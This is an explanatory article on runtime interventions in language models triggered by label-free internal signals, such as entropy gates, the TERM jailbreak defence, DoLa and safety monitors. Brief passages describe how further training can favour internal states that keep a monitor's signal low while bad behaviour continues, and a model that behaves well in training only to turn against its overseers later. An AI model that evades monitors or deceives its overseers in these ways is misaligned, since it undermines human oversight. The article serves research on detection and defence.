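# Failure modes of runtime interventions triggered by label-free internal signals

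## What is a runtime intervention triggered by a label-free internal signal?

A runtime intervention changes how a neural network behaves while it is running, without retraining it. In the systems treated here, the change happens only when some number computed inside the network looks unusual. For instance, a language model might break off an answer when its probabilities for the next word become very spread out. The number is *label-free* if its designers built it without examples labelled good or bad for the behaviour they care about, such as statements marked true or false, or answers marked safe or dangerous. Instead, they assume that unusual values tend to accompany the behaviour they want to prevent.

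Unusual internal signals sometimes do coincide with failures. But many unusual inputs are harmless, and many failures produce ordinary internal signals, so the system can intervene unnecessarily or miss a failure.

### How a transformer produces text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update to it. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of this stream, with every component taking its input from the stream and adding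 its output back. The numbers in the stream and the intermediate results inside the layers are the model's *activations*.

Layers contain two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information between positions: at the current token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the stream a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. A *feed-forward network* then processes each position on its own. If *h*ₗ stands for the stream after layer *l*, then

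*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + (attention updates) + (feed-forward update).

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score *z* for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The model takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and a runtime method can measure a signal and intervene in each one.

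The signal can be measured at several stages. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the separate updates from attention heads and feed-forward networks, the residual stream that sums them, the next-token probabilities, and the spread of meanings across several sampled answers. Some information is lost at each stage. For example, the sum no longer shows which head contributed what, and the probabilities no longer show how long the final vector was. Measuring the spread of meanings usually requires generating many answers to the same question. The other measurements can use computation the model performs anyway, so they take little enough extra compute to make at every token.

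### Signal, trigger and intervention

Every such system has three parts. The *signal* is a number, the *trigger* is the rule that turns that number into a decision, usually a threshold, and the *intervention* is what happens when the trigger fires. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) keep these parts separate in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where a safety score drops below a fixed threshold, and the alarm can then stop the answer or bring in a stronger checker or a human reviewer.

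Other interventions alter the model's computation instead of its text. A designer can add a chosen vector to the residual stream, which is called steering, or shrink a layer's update before it joins the stream. The trigger can also be soft, meaning that the strength of the intervention varies with the signal. *TERM* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), tracks how far the spread of next-token probabilities has moved during the answer, accumulates the deviations, and scales the layers' updates according to the total. Harmless prompts also receive some of this scaling, so a soft trigger still has false alarms, but their effects are weaker.

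The simplest complete example uses *next-token entropy*, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The unit is the bit. Suppose an invented model has a vocabulary of four words, all colours, and has to complete two sentences.

| Next word | Probability after "A ripe tomato is" | −*p* log₂ *p* | Probability after "Anna's front door is" | −*p* log₂ *p* |
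|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| green | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| yellow | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| blue | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| **Entropy** | | **0.62 bits** | | **1.94 bits** |

With four possible words, the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one word has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Suppose the trigger fires when the entropy is above 1.5 bits. The tomato sentence has an entropy of 0.62 bits, so the trigger does not fire and the model writes "red". The door sentence has an entropy of 1.94 bits, so the trigger fires and the system abstains, printing "I don't know" instead of "blue", the most likely word. Abstaining is correct here because the sentence gives no information about the colour of Anna's door.

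If the same model is told "Name any colour", its probabilities could easily be as flat as they were for the door, and the system would refuse a request that has no wrong answer. If the model is asked about the glow around the setting Sun on Mars, which is blue, and puts 0.90 on "red", the entropy is 0.62 bits. The system lets the wrong answer through because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not whether the answer is correct. Liang and colleagues illustrate the same two problems with a small real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its token probabilities on an opinion question were spread over many phrasings of a single stance.

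### Counting the mistakes

An intervention where nothing was wrong is a *false trigger*. The absence of one where something was wrong is a *missed trigger*. Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them bad, gives these counts:

| | Trigger fired | Trigger did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Nothing wrong | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases on which the trigger fires, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases on which it fires, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Even at these rates, 95 of the 135 interventions, or 70%, fell on harmless cases, because there were so many more of them.

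Accuracy would be a poor substitute for the two rates. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warn that when one class is much more common, a detector can score well by always guessing that class. The trigger in the table is right 89.5% of the time, but one that never fired would be right 95% of the time.

The detection rate and the false positive rate both change with the threshold. Researchers use the *AUROC* to judge a signal before choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. If two bad cases score 1.9 and 0.9, and three harmless cases score 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the bad case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is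 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC does not guarantee that any particular threshold has a tolerable false positive rate.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether false alarms are counted per token or per answer. Schirmer and colleagues count them per answer, so a safe answer is wrongly flagged if the monitor fires at any step. If a trigger misfired on 1% of tokens and the misfires were independent, about 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one misfire.

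The same system can have both false and missed triggers. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a detector tuned to flag unfamiliar inputs never fired in the 2,400 generations the intervention was meant for, but it fired on about 7% of held-out familiar generations, where intervening does harm. Anyone looking only at the final answers would have concluded that the intervention had no effect on the target generations, when it had never run on them. This is a good reason to log the trigger separately from the result.

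### What labels add

The main alternative is a *supervised probe*, a small classifier trained on labeled activations. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example, SafeSwitch. One small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that a request is harmful, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. If the product of the two exceeds 0.5, the system switches on a "refusal head", extra weights added to the unembedding that make refusal words more likely. SafeSwitch cut harmful outputs by more than 80% on safety benchmarks. Like the entropy example, it has a signal, a trigger and an intervention, but its signal comes from training on internal states labeled by whether the response was judged harmful.

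Training on labels improves accuracy, but the labels take work to produce. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI trained a probe on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model checking the text.

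A label-free signal can miss many errors that a trained one catches. Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, once with the model's own token probabilities and once with an external model trained to check reasoning steps. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, the trained checker caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with signals from inside the network. Standard uncertainty measures, such as token entropy, did no better than a trained probe given the same kind of input, and often did worse. The activations may well hold information that a label-free formula fails to extract.

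The two approaches overlap, because a system with a label-free signal is often not label-free as a whole. The signal may still need a *calibration set* of ordinary inputs to establish what is usual. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for robot-control models against hidden malicious triggers, estimates the centre, scale and threshold of its score from clean episodes alone. *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026) uses more supervision. Its score is label-free and measures how strongly a small test change propagates through the network, but its threshold comes from a set containing both inputs that suit the intervention and inputs that do not.

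### Why do without labels, and where the idea came from

If labels help this much, the only good reason to go without them is that nobody can get them. A harm may be too new to have any examples, too rare to yield more than a handful, or something nobody has thought of, so there is no category to label. A trigger that responds to departures from normal operation might still detect such harms.

The idea began with image and text classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest softmax probability as a score and showed that it tends to be lower for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score separated familiar images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection"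 for spotting inputs from a different source than the training data. They also tried a measure close to entropy, which gave very similar results. The score's weakness was clear from the start, because a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

Such overconfidence led Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, to look further inside the network. They computed the average activation vector for each class of training image and the usual variation around it, then scored a new image by its *Mahalanobis distance* from the nearest average. This distance is scaled by the usual variation in each direction, so a small step in a direction that varies little can count for more than a large step in one that varies a lot. In one comparison,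 with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, the detection rate for unfamiliar ones rose from 45.6% under the best earlier method to 90.9%. The full method still used labels, because it combined distances from several layers using weights fitted on labelled validation samples.

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a more ambitious version of the idea. His example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is still there. If a thief has tampered with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Christiano proposes finding an explanation of the normal cases in terms of the model's internal workings, then testing whether that explanation still applies on each new input.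 The overseer would not need to have imagined the theft beforehand. The method might also detect when a model that behaved well in training only for strategic reasons turns against its overseers, though he grants that detecting it then would be too late in some high-stakes settings.

This is a stricter test than looking for strange inputs. Christiano notes that a model can process an innocuous input anomalously and an outlier normally. The test also requires an account of what an "explanation" is, which ARC did not have. Practical versions use statistics instead. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fitted detectors to trusted examples and flagged departures from them. This worked on some tasks but not others.

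### Ways to fail

The signal may measure something that only sometimes accompanies the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, pointing out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane as one or the other with high confidence. Even if the signal is sound, the threshold may be wrong, perhaps because someone set it on short questions and then deployed the system on long documents. The intervention can also do damage even when it is triggered at the right moment, as when steering turns a slightly doubtful answer into a garbled one.

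Other failures develop over time. Further training changes the model's activations, so a threshold that suited the old ones may be meaningless for the new ones. If that training rewards outcomes that depend on the trigger not firing, it can also favour internal states that keep the signal low while the bad behaviour continues.

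## How do entropy triggers work?

Entropy triggers use either next-token entropy, as in the tomato and door examples, or *attention entropy*, which measures how evenly an attention head spreads its weight over earlier tokens.

Next-token entropy is available only after every layer has run, which is too late to change the computation that produced it. To intervene at an uncertain token, a designer using this signal must either rerun part of the network for that token or use the previous token's entropy. Attention entropy is available partway through the network, when a change can still affect later layers.

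The three next-token systems below differ mainly in how they deal with this delay. Their entropies are in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of log₂. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Steering at uncertain tokens

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, most tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, and the solution branches at only a few. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, built Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST) to act only at those few. Its gate fires when

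*H* > *θ*,

where *H* is the next-token entropy and *θ* the threshold. For the model they developed it on, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, they set *θ* to 1 nat. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.10 nats and two have 0.69, so the gate fires when the model has roughly three or more live options.

The same threshold did not suit other models. With *θ* at 1, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceeded it at an average of 48 tokens per solution on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The researchers raised *θ* to 2, which cut the average to about 8, close to the development model's. This adjustment needs no correct answers, but it does use the model's own solutions to the test questions. Anyone deploying the system would have to use earlier questions instead and assume that later ones resemble them.

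The intervention is also based on entropy. While the model solved 100 training problems, the researchers recorded the residual stream at one middle layer and the entropy at each token. They then trained a small network, the probe, to map each residual stream vector to a point in hyperbolic space, a curved space well suited to branching structures, with low-entropy states closer to one end than high-entropy states. On held-out problems, the probe ordered 85 to 90% of pairs of states correctly.

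When the gate fires, HEST moves the current point a fixed distance towards the low-entropy end and calculates the change to the residual stream that would produce that move. It then discards what the model has stored for the token, runs the token again with the altered vector and picks the next word from the new probabilities. Without the second run, the edit would take effect one position later, where the model is usually already confident. On MATH-500, the median entropy was 1.23 nats where the gate fired and 0.075 nats at the next position.

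HEST raised average accuracy in all six combinations of three models and two test sets, by 0.08 to 1.07 percentage points, while steering a median of 0.8 to 3.0% of tokens. In a larger test on 5,000 problems, it raised accuracy from 75.8% to 76.8%, correcting 134 wrong answers and breaking 86 right ones. A gain that large is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0015), but the broken answers show that unnecessary interventions can do harm. Most interventions had no immediate effect, since the edit changed the most likely next token at only 2.8 to 10.7% of the steered positions.

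Entropy tracked difficulty in this test. The unmodified model solved 90% of the problems where it had at most ten uncertain tokens, and 21% of those where it had 25 or more. Part of this gap may come from length, since a longer solution has more tokens at which the entropy can cross the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gate alone produced the gain, by keeping the gate and the size of the edit fixed and changing only the edit's direction. The probe's direction raised average accuracy by 0.64 points, while random directions lowered it by 0.07 and the reverse direction lowered it by 0.53, so the gate did not produce the gain by itself. The choice of tokens seems to have mattered too, although the evidence is weaker. In one test on MATH-500, edits at uncertain tokens raised the development model's accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems, while similar edits at every token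 lowered it by 0.2 points and edits at the start of each reasoning step lowered it by 0.4.

HEST is not entirely label-free. The researchers chose how far to move the point by comparing accuracy on 500 training problems with known answers.

### Recomputing uncertain tokens

*Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model extra computation at uncertain tokens instead of pushing it in a chosen direction. The method first runs the unmodified model and records the entropy of every token. The threshold is the lower of 2.5 nats and the 95th percentile of those values, so the gate fires on about 5% of tokens.

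A percentile threshold adapts to each model without labels, but it also fixes the firing rate in advance, so about one token in twenty will receive the intervention even if every answer the model gives is correct.

When the gate fires, the method runs the last *L* layers of the network again. Their new input combines 80% of the vector that originally entered them with 20% of the final layer's output, rescaled to the original vector's length. The method repeats this up to three times, stopping early if the next-token probabilities barely change. Because few tokens trigger the gate, rerunning ten layers of a 36-layer model adds at most 5% more computation.

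The main result depends on running the whole procedure ten times, with *L* from 1 to 10, and taking a majority vote over the final answers. Across eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and six mathematics benchmarks, the vote beat ordinary decoding in 38 of the 48 combinations and matched it in 7.

That is weak evidence about whether the intervention improves any one answer. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, ordinary decoding solved 64.6% of problems. The best single value of *L*, picked after seeing the test results, solved 65.0%, and *L* = 10 solved only 61.6%. Voting over the answers from all ten values of *L* solved 69.2%, but voting over ten ordinary random samples, with no entropy trigger, solved 72.6%. Most of the benefit appears to come from having ten different attempts to vote on. Combining random sampling with different values of *L* did slightly better, solving 74.2%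 with the same number of attempts, a difference of about eight problems in a single run.

The blend also shows that a sparse intervention can severely reduce accuracy. With *L* = 4, raising the share of the final-layer vector from 20% to 50% cut accuracy from 65.0% to 56.6%, and raising it to 70% cut accuracy to 10.4%. The gate was still meant to alter only about one token in twenty, but each altered token becomes part of the context for every later token.

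### Moving the threshold of another trigger

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often mention objects that are not in the picture. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for reducing these errors on two 7-billion-parameter models. In this method, entropy changes the threshold at which a different signal triggers the intervention, rather than triggering it directly.

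That other signal is a risk score. The researchers compared the model's internal states with the image visible and with it masked to obtain a direction *v* associated with using the image. The risk of a state *h* is −cos(*h*, *v*), so it rises as the state points further away from *v*. If the risk exceeds a threshold *θ*, the system adds a multiple of *v* to the residual stream. The researchers set *θ* at the 80th percentile of the risk scores from cases where the model answered correctly. The calibration therefore does use labels, because it requires knowing which answers were correct.

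Entropy then lowers the threshold:

*θ*ₜ = *θ* − *w* *ê*ₜ |*θ*|

*ê*ₜ is the entropy at the previous token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *w* is 0.5. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *θ* was −0.094. The threshold stays at −0.094 after a confident token (*ê*ₜ = 0) and drops to −0.141 after a very uncertain one (*ê*ₜ = 1). A state with a risk of −0.12 would therefore receive the correction only after the uncertain token.

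The absolute value in the formula is easy to overlook. The more familiar version, *θ*(1 − *w* *ê*ₜ), would raise this negative threshold to −0.047 and make uncertain tokens harder to correct. This would reverse the trigger's intended effect, even though the system would otherwise run normally.

Using the previous token's entropy avoids a second run of the network, and the whole method adds only about 2% to the time per token. The first token has no previous entropy, however, so the method has no effect on the first word of an answer. The scale for *ê*ₜ comes from moments when the model was settling on a short answer, and 71.6% of the steps in long captions were above the top of that scale. For those steps *ê*ₜ stays at 1, so the threshold mostly switches between two values instead of varying smoothly.

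Without any correction, 53% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the image. A fixed threshold reduced this to 32%, and the entropy-adjusted one to 29%. The adjusted trigger also fired much more often, on 58% of steps instead of 21%. When Alvi and colleagues lowered the fixed threshold until it fired equally often, the rate was 30.5%. So 21 of the 24 points of improvement did not require entropy, another 1.5 came from intervening more often, and the last 1.5 may come from the timing. The researchers give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that this last margin is modest.

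Entropy can also control how strongly a system intervenes. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) describes another method for vision-language models, in which the maximum steering strength rises smoothly with entropy. *The Density of Thought* (2026) describes a method that uses entropy to guide corrections to a language model's stored keys and values. This method is abbreviated EGDR but is unrelated to the EGDR of Alvi and colleagues.

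Uncertain tokens may not be the best ones to steer. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared several gates with the same intervention budget. The two that changed behaviour most chose tokens by their distance from the target behaviour rather than by entropy.

### From attention entropy to a layer's update

The jailbreak defence *TERM* uses attention entropy, not next-token entropy. Suppose a head spreads its weight over *K* earlier tokens, with weights *p*₁ to *p*_K that sum to one. Its normalised entropy is

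*H* = −(1 / log *K*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Dividing by log *K* keeps the result between 0 and 1. A head that puts equal weight on four tokens has a normalized entropy of 1, and one with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a normalized entropy of 0.12. The method averages this value over all heads in one layer and the last few token positions.

The raw average is a poor warning sign. Harmless prompts can produce broad attention, and short or encoded attacks can produce concentrated attention. The method therefore compares each answer with its own prompt. It computes a baseline, *H*_base, over the last tokens of the prompt and keeps it fixed. At decoding step *t*, the deviation is

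*d*ₜ = *H*ₜ − *H*_base − *δ*,

where *δ* is a small margin that absorbs harmless increases. A positive deviation means that attention has become more diffuse than it was in the prompt, by more than the margin.

Since typical deviations differ in size between models and between stages of an answer, the next step rescales them. The method keeps a running average of the squared deviation, called the second moment, and divides by its square root:

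*v*ₜ = (1 − *α*) *v*ₜ₋₁ + *α* *d*ₜ², starting from *v*₀ = 0

*s*ₜ = *d*ₜ / √max(*ε*, *v*ₜ)

The update rate *α* sets how quickly the average follows new values. The numerical floor *ε* prevents division by a number close to zero.

A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, turns the rescaled deviation into an activation:

*η*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*κ*(*s*ₜ − *θ*)))

The activation is one half when *s*ₜ equals the threshold *θ*, and a larger *κ* makes the rise steeper. The method then accumulates activations over time, so that recent ones still count:

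*C*ₜ = *ρ* *C*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *ρ*) *η*ₜ, starting from *C*₀ = 0

Finally, the accumulated value sets a factor that multiplies the layer's update for the most recent tokens:

*ω*ₜ = 1 − *β* *C*ₜ, but never below −1

new layer output = layer input + *ω*ₜ × (layer's update)

A factor of 1 leaves the layer unchanged, and a factor of 0 removes its update. A factor of −1 subtracts the update instead of adding it, which moves the layer's output from its normal value by twice the length of the update. The bounds on the factor therefore do not guarantee a small change.

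This calculation uses no harmful examples, but the choice of layer makes light use of labelled data. The researchers looked for layers where attention entropy separated harmful requests from grade-school mathematics problems.

### Three decoding steps

The table shows three worked steps. The entropies, the baseline of 0.600 and the margin of 0.010 are invented for illustration. The other settings are the reference values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: *α* = 0.08, *θ* = 0.3, *κ* = 20, *ρ* = 0.5 and *β* = 9. The floor *ε* is small enough to have no effect.

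| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy *H*ₜ | 0.580 | 0.612 | 0.630 |
| Deviation *d*ₜ | −0.030 | +0.002 | +0.020 |
| Running scale √*v*ₜ | 0.0085 | 0.0082 | 0.0097 |
| Rescaled deviation *s*ₜ | −3.54 | 0.25 | 2.07 |
| Activation *η*ₜ | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Accumulated value *C*ₜ | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Factor *ω*ₜ | 1.00 | −0.13 | −1.00 |

At step 1, attention is more concentrated than in the prompt, so the layer works normally. At step 2, the entropy is just above the baseline plus the margin. The deviation is a quarter of the running scale, but that is close enough to the threshold to produce an activation of 0.25, which lowers the factor to −0.13. At step 3, the deviation is about twice the running scale, and the layer's update is fully reversed.

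These settings make the trigger more abrupt than its equations suggest. The factor reaches 0 when *C*ₜ is 0.11 and −1, a complete reversal, when it is 0.22. One full activation raises *C*ₜ from 0 to 0.5, well past both values. A single false trigger can disturb several tokens, because even if no further activation follows, the factor is −1, −1, −0.13, 0.44 and 0.72 over the five steps starting with the activation.

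### How well the defence works

The researchers tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer blocked the harmful aim. The table gives the average share of attacks blocked.

| Model | No defence | Best of seven other defences | *TERM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 91.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 85.9% | 89.3% |

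The benefit varied widely across other models. The rate rose from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 80.0% to 84.6% on Qwen3-32B. The intervention also caused some failures that the averages don't show. On Qwen3-14B, it blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but let through 8.6% that the unmodified model had blocked.

### Why the size of a deviation hardly matters

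The rescaling step has a side effect that follows directly from its equations. Since the running second moment starts at zero, its first value is *v*₁ = *α* *d*₁². If the first deviation is positive, then

*s*₁ = *d*₁ / √(*α* *d*₁²) = 1 / √*α*

The size of the first deviation cancels out when it is rescaled. With *α* = 0.08, the result is 3.54 whether attention entropy has risen above the margin by 0.002 or by 0.2. In the table, a deviation of 0.002 at step 2 gave a factor of −0.13. If the same deviation had come first, the activation would have been almost exactly 1 and the factor −1.

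At the first step, the model has not written anything, so the recent positions that the method averages over are all in the prompt. In their monitoring tests, the researchers used a baseline of 16 tokens and a recent window of 8, so the first deviation compares the last 8 tokens of the prompt with the last 16. A slight difference between the two averages could reverse the layer's update before the answer begins.

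The effect does not disappear later. If the deviation stays at the same positive value *d*, the second moment is *v*ₜ = *d*²(1 − (1 − *α*)ᵗ), and

*s*ₜ = 1 / √(1 − (1 − *α*)ᵗ)

The rescaled deviation again does not depend on *d*. It is 3.54 at step 1, 1.33 at step 10 and 1.01 at step 50, and it tends to 1. Because it stays well above the threshold of 0.3, the activation stays close to 1 throughout. A steady rise of 0.001 above the margin would therefore keep the layer's update reversed for the whole answer, just as a rise of 0.1 would.

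The appendix to *TERM* confirms the derivation. It gives 1/√*α* as an upper limit on the rescaled deviation, and its formula for a constant deviation reaches that limit at the first step and tends to 1 if the deviation is positive. More generally, it proves that multiplying every deviation in an answer by the same positive number leaves the rescaled values unchanged. *TERM* presents this as an advantage because the same settings can then work on models whose entropies vary by different amounts. It also acknowledges that the limits describe the response to a deviation, not how harmful the deviation is, and that accumulation does not guarantee a weak first intervention.

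The size of a deviation still matters in two cases. First, when *v*ₜ is below the numerical floor *ε*, the method divides by √*ε* instead, so a constant deviation *d* smaller than √*ε* settles at *d*/√*ε*, which depends on its size. Although *ε* is meant to prevent a numerical error, it also determines how small a drift must be for the method to ignore it. Second, a deviation's size relative to others in the same answer matters, as at step 2 in the table, where a larger deviation had come just before.

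Above the floor, the method's ability to leave harmless answers alone depends mainly on the baseline, the margin and accumulation. The baseline and the margin determine whether a deviation is positive. Removing the baseline raised the share of harmless requests that went without a proper answer from 1.4% to 77.8%, and removing accumulation raised it to 83.4%. The second result is harder to explain from the equations, because at the reference settings accumulation mostly prolongs an intervention. Perhaps switching the reversal on and off between tokens garbles the text, which would also count as failing to answer.

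A separate test suggests that the accumulated value is a poor detector. The researchers recorded it, without intervening, while each of three models answered 1,200 attack and harmless prompts, and set an alarm threshold that at most 5% of the harmless training prompts would cross. The value detected almost none of the attacks, as one would expect if small, steady rises in entropy also push it close to its maximum on harmless prompts. A version whose direction was aligned to the attacks detected 77.3% of them within 32 steps, so attention entropy did contain useful information, but treating more diffuse attention as a sign of more danger did not capture it.

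The high blocking rates therefore need an explanation other than the signal rising mainly during attacks. Reversing a layer's update may affect different prompts differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, steps with similar accumulated values moved towards refusal in some cases and away from it in others. None of the four ablations applied the reversal at every token or at random tokens, so the results do not show how much of the defence comes from the trigger and how much from the reversal itself.

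## How do triggers based on layers, activations and gradients work?

An entropy trigger summarises a single set of probabilities or attention weights. Other triggers compare the predictions of different layers, compare each layer's update with its usual range, or compare the gradient that a prompt produces with stored gradients.

### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The *logit lens* takes the step that turns the final residual stream into next-token probabilities and applies it to earlier layers:

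*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* norm(*h*ₗ))

Here *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*, *W* is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before unembedding. The result is a provisional prediction, the probabilities the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that this is an approximation. Later layers may overwrite the top token, and they may rely on information that doesn't show up as a top token.

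The logit lens relies on middle layers representing a word in the same direction as the last layer does. They often roughly do, because every layer adds to the same stream. But according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. An apparent disagreement between an early layer and the last one may therefore be a fault of the lens. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a small map for each layer, trained without labels to reproduce the model's own final predictions. Because of this training, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer, which could hide the disagreement that the trigger is meant to measure.

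The usual measure of how far two predictions differ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

*H* is the entropy, so the formula is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the two predictions. The result is 0 bits for identical predictions and 1 bit for predictions with no token in common. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure instead of the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is the same in both directions, has an upper limit, and stays numerically stable when the predictions barely overlap.

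### Contrasting layers with DoLa

The best-known use of this divergence is *DoLa*, a decoding method from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023). They noticed that when LLaMA-7B wrote a name or a date, its provisional predictions kept changing into the last few layers, whereas for function words and words copied from the question, they had settled by the middle of the network. They took the late changes as a sign that the upper layers were adding factual knowledge, and designed DoLa to amplify those changes.

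At every token, DoLa computes the divergence between the last layer and each of a set of candidate layers, and picks the candidate that differs most. It then scores each word by the logarithm of its final probability divided by its probability at the chosen layer, and applies softmax to the scores. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Washington State is", with these invented probabilities:

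| Next word | Chosen layer | Last layer | Ratio | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
| Spokane | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The divergence between the two layers is 0.11 bits. Ordinary decoding would choose Seattle, but DoLa chooses Olympia, the right answer, because its probability rose by the largest factor. A nonsense word whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and be chosen instead. To prevent this, DoLa chooses only among words with at least a tenth of the top word's final probability.

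The researchers tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, and decoding took only 1 to 8% longer. Choosing the contrast layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding, so using the divergence to choose it did help. The choice also depended on validation questions with known answers, which the researchers first used to set a range of candidate layers. The best range was in the upper part of the network for short factual answers and in the lower part for long passages and mathematics.

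DoLa has no threshold. It uses layer disagreement to choose which layer to subtract, but it subtracts at every token, and a small disagreement does not guarantee a small effect. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at the final layer, and 0.72 and 0.28 at the chosen layer. The divergence is below 0.001 bits, yet the ratios of final to chosen-layer probability are 0.97 and 1.07, so the contrast ranks the less likely word first. The rule about eligible words prevents this only where the last layer strongly prefers one word. The contrast can also replace a sensible abstention with an answer. For a question about the effects of red shoes, LLaMA-33B generated a no-comment response without DoLa, but with DoLa it generated the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide.

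*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps the rest of DoLa but uses attention weights to choose the layer to contrast with. On LLaMA-7B, choosing the layer with the lowest attention entropy raised one TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 36.5%. On the five other models, the layer with the highest attention entropy gave scores within two points of the layer with the lowest, so most of the benefit on those models probably comes from contrasting with some layer in the chosen range, not from the signal used to pick it.

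### Stopping an answer when layers agree too early

Other methods use disagreement between layers to change what the system does from one answer or token to the next. Dynamic Focus Decoding, described in *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, adjusts its behaviour according to how much the layers' predictions differ. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer case of a trigger. It uses layer disagreement to decide which answers are worth finishing.

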